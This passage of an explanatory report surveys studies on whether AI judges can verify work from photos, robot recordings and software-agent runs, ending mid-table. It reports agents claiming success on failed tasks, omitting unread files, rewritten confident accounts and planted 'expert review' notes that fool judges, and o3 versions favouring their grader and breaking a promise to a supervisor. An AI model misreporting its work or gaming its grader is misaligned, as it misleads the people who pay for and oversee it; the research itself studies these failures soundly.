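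GPT-6 Astra scored an F1 of 0.72 on these photos, against 0.47 for the next best model, so the error isn't inevitable.

### Misreading the scene or the requirement?

A judge that rejects a good photo may have misread the photo or misunderstood what the hirer wanted, and clearer instructions only help with a misunderstanding. Perrault and colleagues could tell the two apart in three scenes, because the models had to report the property that the requirement depended on: whether the tape leaned, whether the gauge sat on the panel, and whether the roof mount had its bolt and metal flashing. The property was as it should be in every adequate picture of these scenes, so any model that reported a defect had misread the picture.

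| Subject of the picture | Adequate pictures rejected | Defect wrongly reported | Wrong rejections that came with that defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tape measure | 77% | 75% | 97% |
| Angle gauge | 25% | 19% | 74% |
| Roof mount | 49% | 35% | 63% |

The models gave their verdict first, so a model might have rejected a picture for some other reason and then reported a defect to match. To test this, the researchers showed 150 pictures to nine of the models again, asking for the verdict last or not at all. For seven models, the number of reported defects changed no more than when the researchers repeated the original question.

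The two exceptions, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Gemma 4 31B, were among the cheapest models. Gemini reported a defect in 125 of the 150 pictures when it gave a verdict first, but in only 66 when it wasn't asked for one. Gemma's count dropped less, from 92 to 78. Anyone using such a judge should ask about the facts separately, before asking whether to accept the photo.

Most of the wrong rejections in these scenes came from misreading the picture. The analysis doesn't cover the other scenes or explain why models accept inadequate pictures.

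### Why 26 models did no better than one

Perrault and colleagues also took the majority verdict of all 26 models. Its F1 was 0.60, no better than GPT-6 Astra's 0.61 alone, and it cost $322, almost eleven times as much as using Astra.

Shared mistakes are part of the reason, as with written work. If models call an upright tape tilted three times out of four, the majority will usually call it tilted too. The vote also gives weak models the same weight as strong ones, but that can't be the whole explanation, because F1 was still only 0.60 when the researchers instead sent each scene to the model that had done best on it in the other half of the pictures.

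For reading facts, choosing a model for each scene raised the score slightly, to 86%, compared with 84% for the best single model and 83% for the majority answer.

### What the rendered pictures leave out

Perrault and colleagues used real photos for only three factual questions: the reading on a tape, which side of a car was in view, and how severe its damage was. They did not ask the models to judge whether a real photo was adequate. On the factual questions, models that did well on the renderings also tended to do well on the real photos, with rank correlations between 0.63 and 0.79. The adequacy results could plausibly carry over to real photos too, but nobody has checked.

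The standard of adequacy also has a narrow basis, since it comes from only six raters. Four of them wrote the paper, and none was an expert rater. The authors work at Relantic, a company in this field, although the models they tested come from other companies.

More importantly for payment, nobody in the test was trying to cheat. Most of the inadequate pictures are bad because the camera was in the wrong place. A worker trying to get paid without doing the work would send a well-framed photo of another roof, or a fabricated image. The scoring also excludes pictures in which a leaning tape looks upright because of the camera angle, which a cheat might choose to send. The 12% rate therefore reflects honest mistakes, and it could be much higher among workers who try to cheat.

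### Judging whether the job worked

Robotics researchers also need to know whether an attempted task succeeded, and they have tested more directly whether AI models can judge this. In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) collected 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public datasets, mostly of robot arms handling or assembling objects. Three quarters of the failures were unstaged. They gave each of 13 models the instruction and the recording, usually a video, and asked whether the task had succeeded.

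The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so guessing scores 0.50. The models did well when success depended on whether an object had visibly moved. They did little better than chance when success depended on contact, such as whether a peg had gone fully into its hole, and none scored above 0.60 on contact-heavy assembly. A photo of human work can have the same problem, since a tightened bolt looks much like one that is in its hole but still loose.

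When the evidence was ambiguous, the models tended to judge the attempt successful. This is closer to the leniency of judges on written work than to the strictness over tape measures. The same judge can make both kinds of error, rejecting a good photo because it reports a defect that isn't there and accepting failed work because the real defect is too small for it to detect.

More reasoning didn't remove the bias towards success, and wrong answers tended to have longer reasoning. Five models trained specifically to detect robot failures did worse than all but the smallest general-purpose model. Cropping the recording to the relevant part raised the best model's score by about 2 percentage points.

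FailBench also shows that a test on a single dataset can be misleading. Navasardyan and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 0.89 on one collection of robot recordings, but its average across their datasets was 0.69.

### Seeing the evidence and drawing the wrong conclusion

Some errors happen even when the model has seen what it needs. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Enough*, asked five models questions such as "What color is the car?" about photos that showed several cars. The right response was to list the possibilities or ask which car was meant. The models nearly always gave a single answer. When the researchers told them to list the candidates first, most did better, but many responses listed several cars and still picked one.

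Marking the candidates in the photo made little difference for four of the five models. When the prompt also told them to inspect the candidates, judge whether the question identified only one, and then decide, those four responded correctly 87% to 91% of the time. A judge that makes a similar mistake could release a payment. For example, if a photo shows one air conditioner on the wall and another still in its box, the judge might answer "yes" to "Is the unit installed?" without asking which unit the job was for.

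Dai and colleagues also tested whether models could name the stage of an activity from a photo, such as preparing, working or finished. The five models averaged 27% accuracy when a material or object was changing state and 45% for assembly work. Accuracy rose to about 80% on both when the researchers told the models which two stages the photo lay between and what evidence to check.

Part of that gain came from having fewer answers to choose from. In a stricter count of the change-of-state photos, which treated unreadable replies as wrong, naming the two candidate stages raised accuracy from 26% to 56%. Adding the instructions about evidence and a fixed answer format raised it to 77%. On photos of drawing and craft work, though, accuracy fell from 79% with only the two stages named to 43% with the full instructions.

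A hirer knows that payment depends on whether the work is finished and can ask the judge about that, but doesn't know in advance which stage the photo shows. When Dai and colleagues gave three of the models instructions for the wrong pair of stages, accuracy on change-of-state photos fell to 27%, from 46% with general instructions. The models also couldn't reliably choose the right pair themselves.

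These results are less certain than those on ambiguous questions. Each main activity had only 60 photos, and a model choosing the wrong stage doesn't by itself show that it detected the evidence and misused it. Human annotators also found some stages hard to tell apart, and their agreement on a sample of 120 photos was a kappa of 0.72.

The findings don't contradict the tape-measure results. RealityBench gave models an explicit requirement, which they mostly applied correctly to what they reported seeing. With Dai and colleagues' basic questions, the models had to work out for themselves what they could conclude from the evidence.

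### Evidence that isn't in the picture

A judge can also say that a missing part is present. For *MissingBench-Verified*, Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026) made 452 images by removing one essential part of an object, such as a bicycle's handlebar or a kettle's spout, from real photographs. They then asked nine models released in 2026 whether the part was visible.

The models correctly answered "not visible" on only 40% to 70% of the edited images. Gemini 3.8 Flash was best, at 70%, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 54% and GPT-6.1 Sol 47%. On the original photos, the models were right at least 94% of the time, so they recognised the parts when present. Human annotators were right on 98% of the edited images, but that figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers re-edited images that most annotators got wrong.

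The models probably report a missing handlebar as present because bicycles normally have one. The error rate may be lower for parts that workers often forget, since their absence is less unusual. The error still matters for a payment system, because a nearly finished job looks very much like a finished one in a photo. Telling the models that a separate detector had failed to find the part improved their answers, but 44% to 85% of the original errors remained.

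The models made many of these errors on the same images, and all nine missed the absence in 73 of the 452 images. If their errors had been independent, their individual error rates would predict fewer than one such image.

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) asked leading models questions about images without supplying the images. On average, the models confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time. They made up specific licence plates, expiry dates and locations. If a worker's upload fails, a judge may therefore describe a photo that it never received, and nothing in its answer would show that anything was wrong.

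*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) extended this test to blank images and wrong images. Ten fairly small open models answered as if the image supported the question between 45% and 88% of the time. An AI judge counted these answers, and a comparison with human labels showed that it counted too many, so the true rates are probably lower. In one model, an instruction to answer directly raised the rate from 45% to 90%, which is a concern for any system that asks only for "accept" or "reject".

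Ahmed and colleagues then trained the models to decline when the image didn't support the question. The rate fell to between 3% and 18%, but the models also refused more valid images. Wrong refusals by Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model they studied most closely, rose from about 3% to 15%. In a payment system, each wrong refusal would send an honest worker's photo to another review.

The training almost eliminated answers about blank images, which ordinary software can detect anyway. It worked least well when the image was of the expected type but showed the wrong subject, such as a different patient's chest X-ray. Qwen2.5-VL-7B still answered about 24% of these as if they were the right image, down from 38%. The equivalent in a system that pays for roof work is a clear, real photo of the neighboring roof.

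The repair shops in RealityBench guard against such mix-ups by photographing the car with a board that shows its identification number. But the check works only if the judge can read that number, and the average model often misread it.

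## Can an AI judge tell whether a software agent finished its task?

Computer tasks are a good test of AI judges because the computer keeps a record of the result, whereas photos of physical work come with no such record. If an agent reports that it has refunded a customer, a short program can look for the refund in the company's database. The same program can check thousands of attempts without relying on anything the agent wrote.

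The record can also reveal failures that don't show on the screen. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) describes an agent that types the correct formula into a spreadsheet but closes the window before saving the file. Every screenshot looks right, but the file on disk doesn't contain the formula.

The checking programs make mistakes too. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) inspected the office-software runs in *AJ-Bench* by hand because the original scripts couldn't cover every case. In this section, ground truth usually means what a program found in the system, but for web tasks it often means what human annotators decided.

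### How often agents report work they haven't done

False success occurs when an agent claims in its final message that it completed a task, but the system's state shows that it did not. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured false success in 9,876 runs from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which a simulated customer asks an agent for help with a flight, an order or a phone service. The agents used eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

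The agents failed in 1,730 runs. They reported success in 616 of these, admitted failure in 753, and left it unclear in 361.

| Domain | Runs | Failures | Failures reported as success | Success reports that were false (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 11% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 12% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 0.4% |

The last column is calculated from Advani's counts, assuming the agents also reported success in every run that succeeded. On that assumption, if a buyer had paid whenever an agent reported success, about one in nine payments would have been for an airline or retail task that the agent had not completed.

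GPT-5.2 reported success in 13% of its failures, while Qwen3-Max-Thinking did so in 79%. In its written reasoning, Qwen tended to argue that an action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could check the state of the system independently. This may explain the 3% figure, so independent checking is worth testing. But Advani's results don't show that it works, because only one domain allowed it, that domain had only 15 false successes, and its tasks also differed from the others in other ways.

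Advani used the benchmark's database check to decide whether a run had failed, and word patterns to decide whether the agent had claimed success. In a human check of 200 failed runs, the patterns matched the human labels 91.5% of the time. Errors in the patterns could shift some failures between "false success" and "honest failure", but they couldn't turn a completed task into a failed one.

A second set of runs doesn't rely on word patterns. In AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps such as email and payments, some agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" to a database. In 1,425 (76%) of the 1,879 failed runs with such an entry, the agent wrote "success". The share was higher on the easiest tasks (88%) than on the hardest (70%). The 76% doesn't describe software agents in general, because these agents used older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, and Advani left out runs that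 stopped without an entry and two agent designs that never wrote "fail".

Newer agents still overstate what they have done. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. In 59% to 96% of the incomplete runs, depending on the model, the agent misled the reader by claiming a complete review or not mentioning the gap. A judge that read only the final report of such a run would have no way to notice the unread file.

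### Judges that read the transcript

Advani then tested whether AI judges could tell false successes from true ones. Five models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) read transcripts of customer-service runs, including the agent's calls to the company's systems and the replies. Each judge gave a verdict and a confidence level, and Advani combined the two into a score for how likely the run was to be a false success.

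The metric was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here it is the probability that a judge gives a higher score to a randomly chosen false success than to a randomly chosen true one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on the buyer's threshold for rejecting a claim or on the base rate of false successes.

The best score was 0.640, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when Advani removed the agent's final message. With the message included, it scored 0.576. GPT-4o scored 0.488 on complete transcripts, slightly worse than guessing. Asking the judges to work through a checklist or go turn by turn helped little. Sonnet scored only 0.632 even when given the benchmark's own task specification, with the list of expected actions.

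The judges responded to confident language. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of them scored runs that ended with a claim of success 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completeness than runs that ended with an admission of failure, regardless of the real outcome. But removing the final message helped only a little, so the agent's wording can't be the whole problem. If the judges read the same transcripts as Advani's classifiers, which cut off each system reply at 300 characters, they may also not have seen some of the decisive evidence. All five judges date from 2025 or earlier, so current models might do better.

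Advani trained much simpler classifiers that did better than the judges. They count words and pairs of words in a run and learn which ones go with false success. On tasks that were not in the training data, their AUROC was about 0.83. They take about a millisecond per run, compared with about four seconds for a judge. But they need labelled examples from the same kind of work. A classifier trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, scored below 0.70. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain, the simplest version scored between 0.79 and 0.83.

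Two of Advani's other comparisons are weaker than they look. In the first, a reviewer checks only the 10% of runs with the highest scores. This catches 72% of false successes with the classifier, compared with 13% with the best judge. But Advani's precision figures imply that about 7% of the runs the classifier scored were false successes, compared with about 45% of the runs the judge scored. At that 45% rate, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of runs can catch only about 22% of the false successes. The AUROC figures are a fairer comparison because they don't depend on the share of runs that are false successes.

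The second is the AppWorld test, in which the best judge scored 0.54 and the classifier 0.95. Every run in this test had failed, and the AUROC measured how well the scores separated false claims of success from honest failures. A perfect judge would have marked every run as failed and so scored about 0.5. The judges also saw only the agent's calls, not the replies. The classifier's 0.95 reflects how well it identified which failed agents had claimed success. Because the test contained no true claims of success, it can't show a buyer whether either method can tell true claims from false ones.

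### Changing only the agent's account

Confident and hesitant runs may differ in more than wording. To isolate the effect of wording, researchers at the University of Michigan, LG AI Research and the University of Illinois had a model rewrite the agent's step-by-step reasoning in 800 runs on web tasks (*Gaming the Judge*, 2026). The agent's actions and the screenshots stayed the same, so the correct verdict did too. Nine vision-language models judged both versions.

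With the original reasoning, the judges' false acceptance rates ranged from 6% for o4-mini to 42% for Pixtral 12B. The most damaging rewrites invented progress, by describing steps as complete when the agent had never completed them. They raised the false acceptance rates of GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V by 20 to 30 percentage points. GPT-4o went from accepting about 29% of failed runs to accepting about 56%. A more confident tone with no new claims added 5 to 10 points, and a tone of careful deliberation had a smaller effect. (The paper's abstract mentions increases of up to 90%, but that is relative to the original rate.)

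In one run, an agent looking for a hotel package selected 31 March as the arrival date when the task said 30 March. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rejected the run because of the error. When the account of the run was rewritten to describe the date as correct, the same judge accepted the run, although the record still included the click on 31 March.

Judges that were better at reading images were also better at resisting misleading accounts, but they weren't immune. Accounts that blamed the website for the agent's difficulties raised o4-mini's false acceptance rate by 7.5 percentage points, more than doubling it. Accounts that invented progress still raised GPT-4o's rate by 17.5 points when the researchers replaced the screenshots with written descriptions, so poor image reading doesn't fully explain the errors. A judge's accuracy on ordinary runs was also a poor guide to how well it resisted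 a misleading account.

Warning judges not to trust the agent's reasoning reduced the effect of invented progress from 27 points to 18 for GPT-4o, and from 7.5 to 3 for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. For Pixtral, the effect fell only from 36 to 32. A rubric of key points helped some judges, but less consistently. Taking a majority vote over repeated verdicts also gave only partial protection.

These defences also made the judges reject more runs that had succeeded. In some cases, strong warnings or removing all of the agent's reasoning lowered the share of successful runs that judges accepted by 10 to 20 percentage points. The reasoning apparently helps a judge understand why the agent clicked where it did.

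The labels are a possible weakness because GPT-5 supplied them for 500 of the 800 runs. One person checked 50 of its labels and agreed with all of them, but the reported scores imply that at most four of those 50 runs had succeeded. The check therefore supports the "failure" labels, which the false acceptance rates depend on, much more strongly than the "success" labels.

The rewrites show how much a misleading account can sway a judge, but not how often agents produce one. In a smaller test on 50 tasks, however, the researchers simply told an agent to sound confident and play down problems. Two judges overestimated its success rate by about 20 and 23 percentage points, although it did no better than an agent told to report problems plainly. An agent could also learn to report this way in training if its reward comes from a judge that can be misled by such reports.

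### How Microsoft's Universal Verifier works

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the Universal Verifier, a judge for web tasks that doesn't assume the agent's account is true, and compares it with two earlier judges. The WebVoyager judge reads up to 30 screenshots and the agent's final answer, then gives one verdict. WebJudge extracts key points from the task, selects the most relevant screenshots, and reads them with the full list of actions. It isn't given the final answer, which may be false.

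In tests of earlier judges on AgentRewardBench, a collection of 1,302 web-agent runs labeled by experts, at least 30% of the runs each judge accepted had failed.

In one example from Rosset and colleagues, an agent is asked to find the best men's face wash according to GQ or Men's Health and buy it on Amazon. The Universal Verifier writes a rubric from this instruction alone, before it sees the agent's run. The rubric has three criteria: identify the product, find it on Amazon, and take the purchase as far as the agent has permission to go. An early version wrote the rubric and scored the run in a single model call, and it tended to write criteria that the agent had already met.

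A rubric should require only what the task requires. One task was to find a concert and some songs by its performers. An early rubric also required ticket prices and web links, so an agent failed despite doing everything the user wanted. Some criteria are conditional. If a task says to buy organic blueberries or, if there are none, non-organic ones, the verifier drops whichever criterion doesn't apply once it has determined what was in stock. Better rubrics accounted for about half of the improvement in kappa during development.

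Next, the verifier scores every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion and keeps the few most relevant to each. In the face-wash run, the page that names the winning product matters for the first criterion and the checkout page for the third. A judge that looks only at the last few screenshots could miss the page that names the product, while one that looks at all the screenshots at once could overlook a detail in the middle.

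The verifier then scores the rubric twice, first using only the record of what the agent did and wrote, then adding the screenshots. If the screenshots contradict the record, the verifier goes by the screenshots. In the face-wash run, the agent lost a point for writing the brand name as "Caron" when the page showed "Cardon". In another run, the agent reported a 6.2% improvement from a research paper, but the abstract on its screen showed 2.8%.

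A separate step checks for side effects, since a rubric can't list everything an agent shouldn't do. One user asked only for a comparison of shipping costs for a car part, but the agent also added the part to the shopping cart.

Finally, the verifier scores process and outcome separately. The process score is the share of applicable points the agent earned, from 0 to 1. The outcome is a yes-or-no verdict on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. An agent that finds the right product but has no password for the login page can get full marks for process and still fail on outcome. A buyer would use the outcome to pay for results and might use the process score to pay for effort.

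All this takes many model calls. A run with 47 screenshots and three criteria needed 65, although many can be made at the same time.

### Better design or a newer model?

Rosset and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with human labels of each run's outcome on two sets of runs, all by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft agent. Their own experts labelled 140 runs (the Microsoft set), and annotators from the company Browserbase labelled another 106. Each pair of figures in the table gives the Microsoft set first.

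| Judge | Model | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45% / 60% | 24% / 12% | 0.31 / 0.13 |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10% / 28% | 44% / 18% | 0.43 / 0.36 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% / 40% | 33% / 12% | 0.44 / 0.26 |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% / 26% | 57% / 29% | 0.33 / 0.31 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% / 8% | 32% / 31% | 0.64 / 0.58 |

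The Universal Verifier accepted very few failed runs but rejected nearly a third of the successful ones. GPT-6 Astra rejected about the same share of adequate photos in RealityBench.

The Universal Verifier's advantage comes partly from its design and partly from its model. Rosset and colleagues attribute it to the design alone, because the older judges' kappa improved only modestly when they switched to GPT-5.2. But the switch also cut WebVoyager's false acceptance rate on the Microsoft set from 45% to 10%, most of the way to the Universal Verifier's 1%. In a separate test on the same set, the Universal Verifier accepted 36% of failed runs when it used GPT-4o for every step.

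The judge's design matters too. When both used GPT-4o, the Universal Verifier made fewer errors of both kinds than WebVoyager, and its kappa was 0.53 compared with 0.31. With GPT-5.2, it again had lower rates of both errors on the Microsoft set. The newer model seems to have made all the judges stricter, while the Universal Verifier's design seems to have made it better at telling success from failure.

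The 1% figure is probably too optimistic, because Rosset and colleagues tuned the verifier on the Microsoft set over dozens of experiments. The set also appears to contain only about 59 failed runs, too few to rule out a true rate of 5%.

The table's Browserbase comparison favours the Universal Verifier over the other two judges because it uses labels that annotators revised after seeing that verifier's verdicts and reasons. The annotators first judged each run on their own. After seeing the verifier's output, they changed 34 outcome judgments, 31 of them from success to failure in agreement with the verifier. Against the original judgments, the verifier's kappa was only 0.39, and it rejected 62% of the runs that the annotators had called successful.

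Still, many of the changes seem to have been corrections. In one run, the agent used the right filters to look for the cheapest used Porsche, and an annotator accepted its answer without noticing a cheaper car in the same results. People, like AI judges, can give too much credit to work that looks methodical. The verifier's agreement with a careful person is therefore probably higher than 0.39. But the claim that it agrees with people as well as they agree with each other (a kappa of about 0.57 before they saw the verifier's output) depends on the revised labels.

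An agent's measured success rate can depend heavily on the judge. On the WebVoyager benchmark, the original judge accepted 90.6% of a GPT-5 agent's runs, while the Universal Verifier accepted 71.0%. For Fara-7B, the figures were 74.6% and 37.9%. A developer paid for each accepted Fara-7B run would earn about twice as much under the original judge.

### Why the studies reach such different verdicts

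The studies differ in the evidence given to the judges, the kind of verdict requested and the measure used, so the last column of this table can't be used to rank the judges.

| Study | Evidence | Form of the verdict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advani, customer service | Transcript with system calls and replies | One verdict with a confidence level | AUROC of 0.64 at best |
| *Gaming the Judge*, original runs | Screenshots, actions and the agent's reasoning | One verdict | 6% to 42% of failed runs accepted |
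| Rosset and colleagues | Screenshots chosen for each criterion, actions and final answer | Rubric, then a separate outcome verdict | 1% and 8% of failed runs accepted |

Screenshots show the final state of some tasks better than others. *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (2026) points out that a visible effect, such as an applied filter, is often enough to verify a web task, but desktop tasks more often require looking inside files and programs. This helps explain how the Universal Verifier could do well from screenshots alone, though it would have more trouble with the unsaved spreadsheet.

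Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) built VeriCUA, a judge that can inspect the machine after the agent stops. It looks at the application, writes a rubric, then reads the files, databases or screens needed to check each requirement. It can use the agent's own message to decide where to look, but never as proof. In a comparison with Gemini 3 Flash in every judge, VeriCUA accepted 13.9% of failed runs on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, while a judge without access to the machine accepted 27.9%. The rates were 7.7% and 15.4% on Android phone tasks, and 5.4% and 24.8% on scientific software. VeriCUA also rejected about 80% of the agents' false reports of completion.

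Part of this caution arises because VeriCUA gave no verdict on 18% to 30% of runs, which Sun and colleagues counted as rejections. A payment system would need a person or another check to decide those runs. A judge with access to the machine can still be wrong if it looks in the wrong place. Programs written by a model to check each OSWorld task accepted 25.9% of failures. In Shi and colleagues' broader test of 516 runs, judges that could use tools to inspect the environment scored 0.13 higher in F1 than judges that couldn't, but still averaged only 0.72.

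A judge with access to the machine has less need for the agent's account. In *StateAct* (2026), the program that decides whether an agent may stop receives the original instruction and has access to the machine, but it never receives the agent's messages or plan. It also requires evidence from the file or record named in the task and rejects evidence from a side file that the agent made. *Gaming the Judge* found that a judge with only screenshots can lose useful context when the agent's account is removed, but the *StateAct* judge can look up what it needs on the machine.

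An AI judge can agree with people more often, given the same evidence, if it describes that evidence before reaching a verdict. In *EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a model first wrote down what each screenshot showed, then compared the agent's claims with those notes. It agreed with people on 89% to 97% of judgments, depending on the length of the run. When the same model judged the screenshots directly, it agreed on 58% to 72%.

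The verdict also depends on what the judge is asked. In Nam and colleagues' test, a Gemini agent's answers appeared to complete 83% of the tasks, but what the agent had seen on the screen fully supported only 49%. In one case, the agent recommended an online course without opening the course's page. A judge instructed to check only whether the answer sounds right would accept this recommendation, which might be correct even though it was unsupported. But a buyer who paid for someone to check the page would not have received that service.

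Specific criteria also make judging easier. *WindowsWorld* (Li, Li et al., 2026) used checkpoints that people had reviewed in advance, such as "the target file is open". On 100 desktop tasks, an AI judge agreed with the consensus of two people at a kappa of 0.87 on the checkpoints and 0.83 on the final result. This agreement is far higher than in most of the results on open-ended writing, but someone has to prepare the checkpoints for each task.

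Structure may not help the judges in Advani's test, though. Their transcripts already included the replies from the company's systems, and neither a checklist nor the full task specification helped much. The failures they had to catch were also harder, because Advani's main comparison left out every run in which the agent admitted that it had failed, and the Microsoft and Browserbase sets had no such filter. Nobody has run the Universal Verifier on the customer-service transcripts, so we don't know how much of the gap comes from its design.

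Even a judge that finds the right evidence can give the wrong verdict. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) let four judges run code, query databases and open files, then added a false note saying that an expert had already reviewed the run. The note reversed up to 40% of the verdicts that had been correct without it, depending on the judge and the dataset. In 67% to 75% of these reversals by the two Claude judges, the judge had investigated and reached the right conclusion but then deferred to the note.

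On four of the five datasets, notes with a verdict of failure did more damage than notes with a verdict of success, so an honest claimant could lose a payment because of a careless earlier review. A dishonest claimant could try to get a payment by adding a note that the agent had succeeded. Brown and colleagues found that a note had about half the effect when it appeared in the middle of the agent's own record, which a claimant may be able to write.

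## What happens when claimants adapt to the judge?

Most of the error rates so far were measured on submissions that nobody had tailored to the judge. When payment depends on the verdict, claimants have a reason to find out what the judge accepts and submit more of it.

The base rate of false claims rises if making them becomes profitable. The false acceptance rate can also rise, even if the judge stays the same, because the measured rate is an average over one particular mix of false claims. For example, people who wanted to cheat GPT-6 Astra could take only angle-gauge jobs, its weak spot in RealityBench. If their photos fooled it as often as the ones in the test did, the buyer would face a false acceptance rate of 41% instead of the overall 12%.

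### A report scored on length and citations

Moritz Hardt and colleagues described this situation mathematically in *Strategic Classification* (2015). Strategic classification is a game between a Jury, which decides what to accept, and a Contestant, who wants to get accepted. The Jury moves first and publishes a rule f, which gives each submission a value of +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). The Contestant knows the rule and can turn a submission x into a different one, y, at a cost c(x, y). For each x, the Contestant picks the y that maximises

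f(y) − c(x, y)

The Jury's score is the share of cases in which its verdict on the altered submission matches the correct verdict on the original. In this model, altering a submission never makes a false claim true, so a worker who responds to a strict judge by doing the work is not gaming it. An ordinary accuracy test scores the rule on submissions the Contestant has not altered.

Suppose a buyer pays $40 for a research report. The judge gives one point per page and one per citation, and the pass mark is 10. No AI judge uses a formula this simple, but one that favours long, well-referenced reports behaves a little like this. At first nobody knows the rule. People who did the research submit six pages with eight citations and score 14. People who skipped it submit three pages with two citations and score 5, so the judge correctly passes the first group and fails the second.

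Once claimants learn the rule, they can add padding to raise their score, at a cost of $1 per point. Someone who did no research can spend $5 to reach the pass mark and collect $40. If everyone who did no research does this, the false acceptance rate rises from 0% to 100%.

The buyer can respond by raising the pass mark to 46. A sham report then needs 41 more points, which cost $41, so faking costs more than the $40 payment. But honest claimants also need 32 more points, so they spend $32 of their $40 on pages and citations that nobody wants. Raising the pass mark also works only if padding is expensive. If a language model produces it for 5 cents a point, $40 buys 800 points, and the pass mark would have to be above 805 to deter faking. A better response is to score something that costs little to supply if the claimant did the work and a lot if they didn't.

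Finding the best rule is hard in general. *Strategic Classification* proves that, for some kinds of cost, no efficient algorithm can always get very close to the best rule unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. This holds even if the Jury knows the correct verdict on every original submission. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) gives a similar result for the more modest goal of finding a rule that no small change would improve. These results describe worst cases, so a particular buyer may have an easier problem.

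The model also assumes that claimants know the rule. Real claimants have to learn it from past verdicts, from each other, or by resubmitting until something passes.

### The curl bug bounty

The maintainers of curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data, paid for reports of security flaws from 2019 until January 2026. *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), by lead maintainer Daniel Stenberg, describes what happened to the reports. By July 2025 the maintainers had paid more than $90,000 for 81 genuine vulnerabilities, or about $1,100 each.

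In the first half of 2025 the project received about two reports a week, or roughly 50 in total. About 5% identified genuine vulnerabilities, and Stenberg classed about 20% as "AI slop". The rest didn't identify a vulnerability either. Stenberg calls some of these human slop, though the team often suspected that an AI had written them and couldn't immediately tell.

People did all the checking. Each report took up three or four of the security team's seven members for 30 minutes to three hours, or 1.5 to 12 person-hours in total. With one genuine report in 20, the team spent between 30 and 240 person-hours for each vulnerability it confirmed. Stenberg notes that some members might have only three hours a week for curl, and that eight such reports had arrived in the previous week.

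The reporters spent much less effort. Even a 1% chance of an average award is worth about $11, a good return on a few minutes with a chatbot. But Stenberg thought that many of them believed they were helping, so the false reports probably came from both opportunists and people whom an AI had misled.

The maintainers tried several simpler remedies first. According to LWN, a news site that covers free software, Stenberg added a form that required reporters to declare any use of AI. The form worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting they had used AI. Banned reporters could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but the reports kept coming.

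The curl project had already received 20 submissions in 2026, seven of them within sixteen hours, when Stenberg announced in January that its bug bounty would close, according to ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*. The bounty ended because of "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith", according to the notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*.

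The reports then improved. In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), Stenberg says that slop is no longer a problem. The project was receiving about twice as many reports as in 2025, nearly all written with AI, and 15% to 16% described a real vulnerability. That is roughly one real vulnerability every week and a half, compared with one every ten weeks in early 2025. Reports that didn't describe a vulnerability also increased, from just under two a week to more than three, although more of them now pointed out some other bug.

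The end of the rewards may not explain this trend, because AI tools were improving at the same time and maintainers of 27 other projects told Stenberg in an informal poll that they were seeing it too. Curl's figures alone aren't enough to separate the two causes.

People checked the reports in this case, so it provides no error rate for an AI judge. It does show that a false report can take a lot of work to check, even when the checker catches it. An AI judge would reduce the work needed for each check, but it would also accept some false reports, and paying for one would encourage more.

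### Training that makes a model side with its grader

Software agents can adapt before a buyer uses them. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt many tasks, scores the attempts with an automatic grader, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The model may learn to do the task properly or to work out what the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards the right thing, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which it has learned.

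In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the influence of graders from that of users by giving models false beliefs about what each preferred. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and articles. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred the opposite, while in the other copy's documents these preferences were reversed. If each copy then wrote code in the style its grader supposedly liked, the grader had more influence on the model than the users did.

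Across 14 coding tests, later versions of o3 sided with the grader more than earlier versions did, whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. The results changed much less over the run when the documents instead set two of those other parties against each other.

Højmark and colleagues also tested the model's honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but it needed that tool to finish its coding task. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other copy's documents, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

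| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
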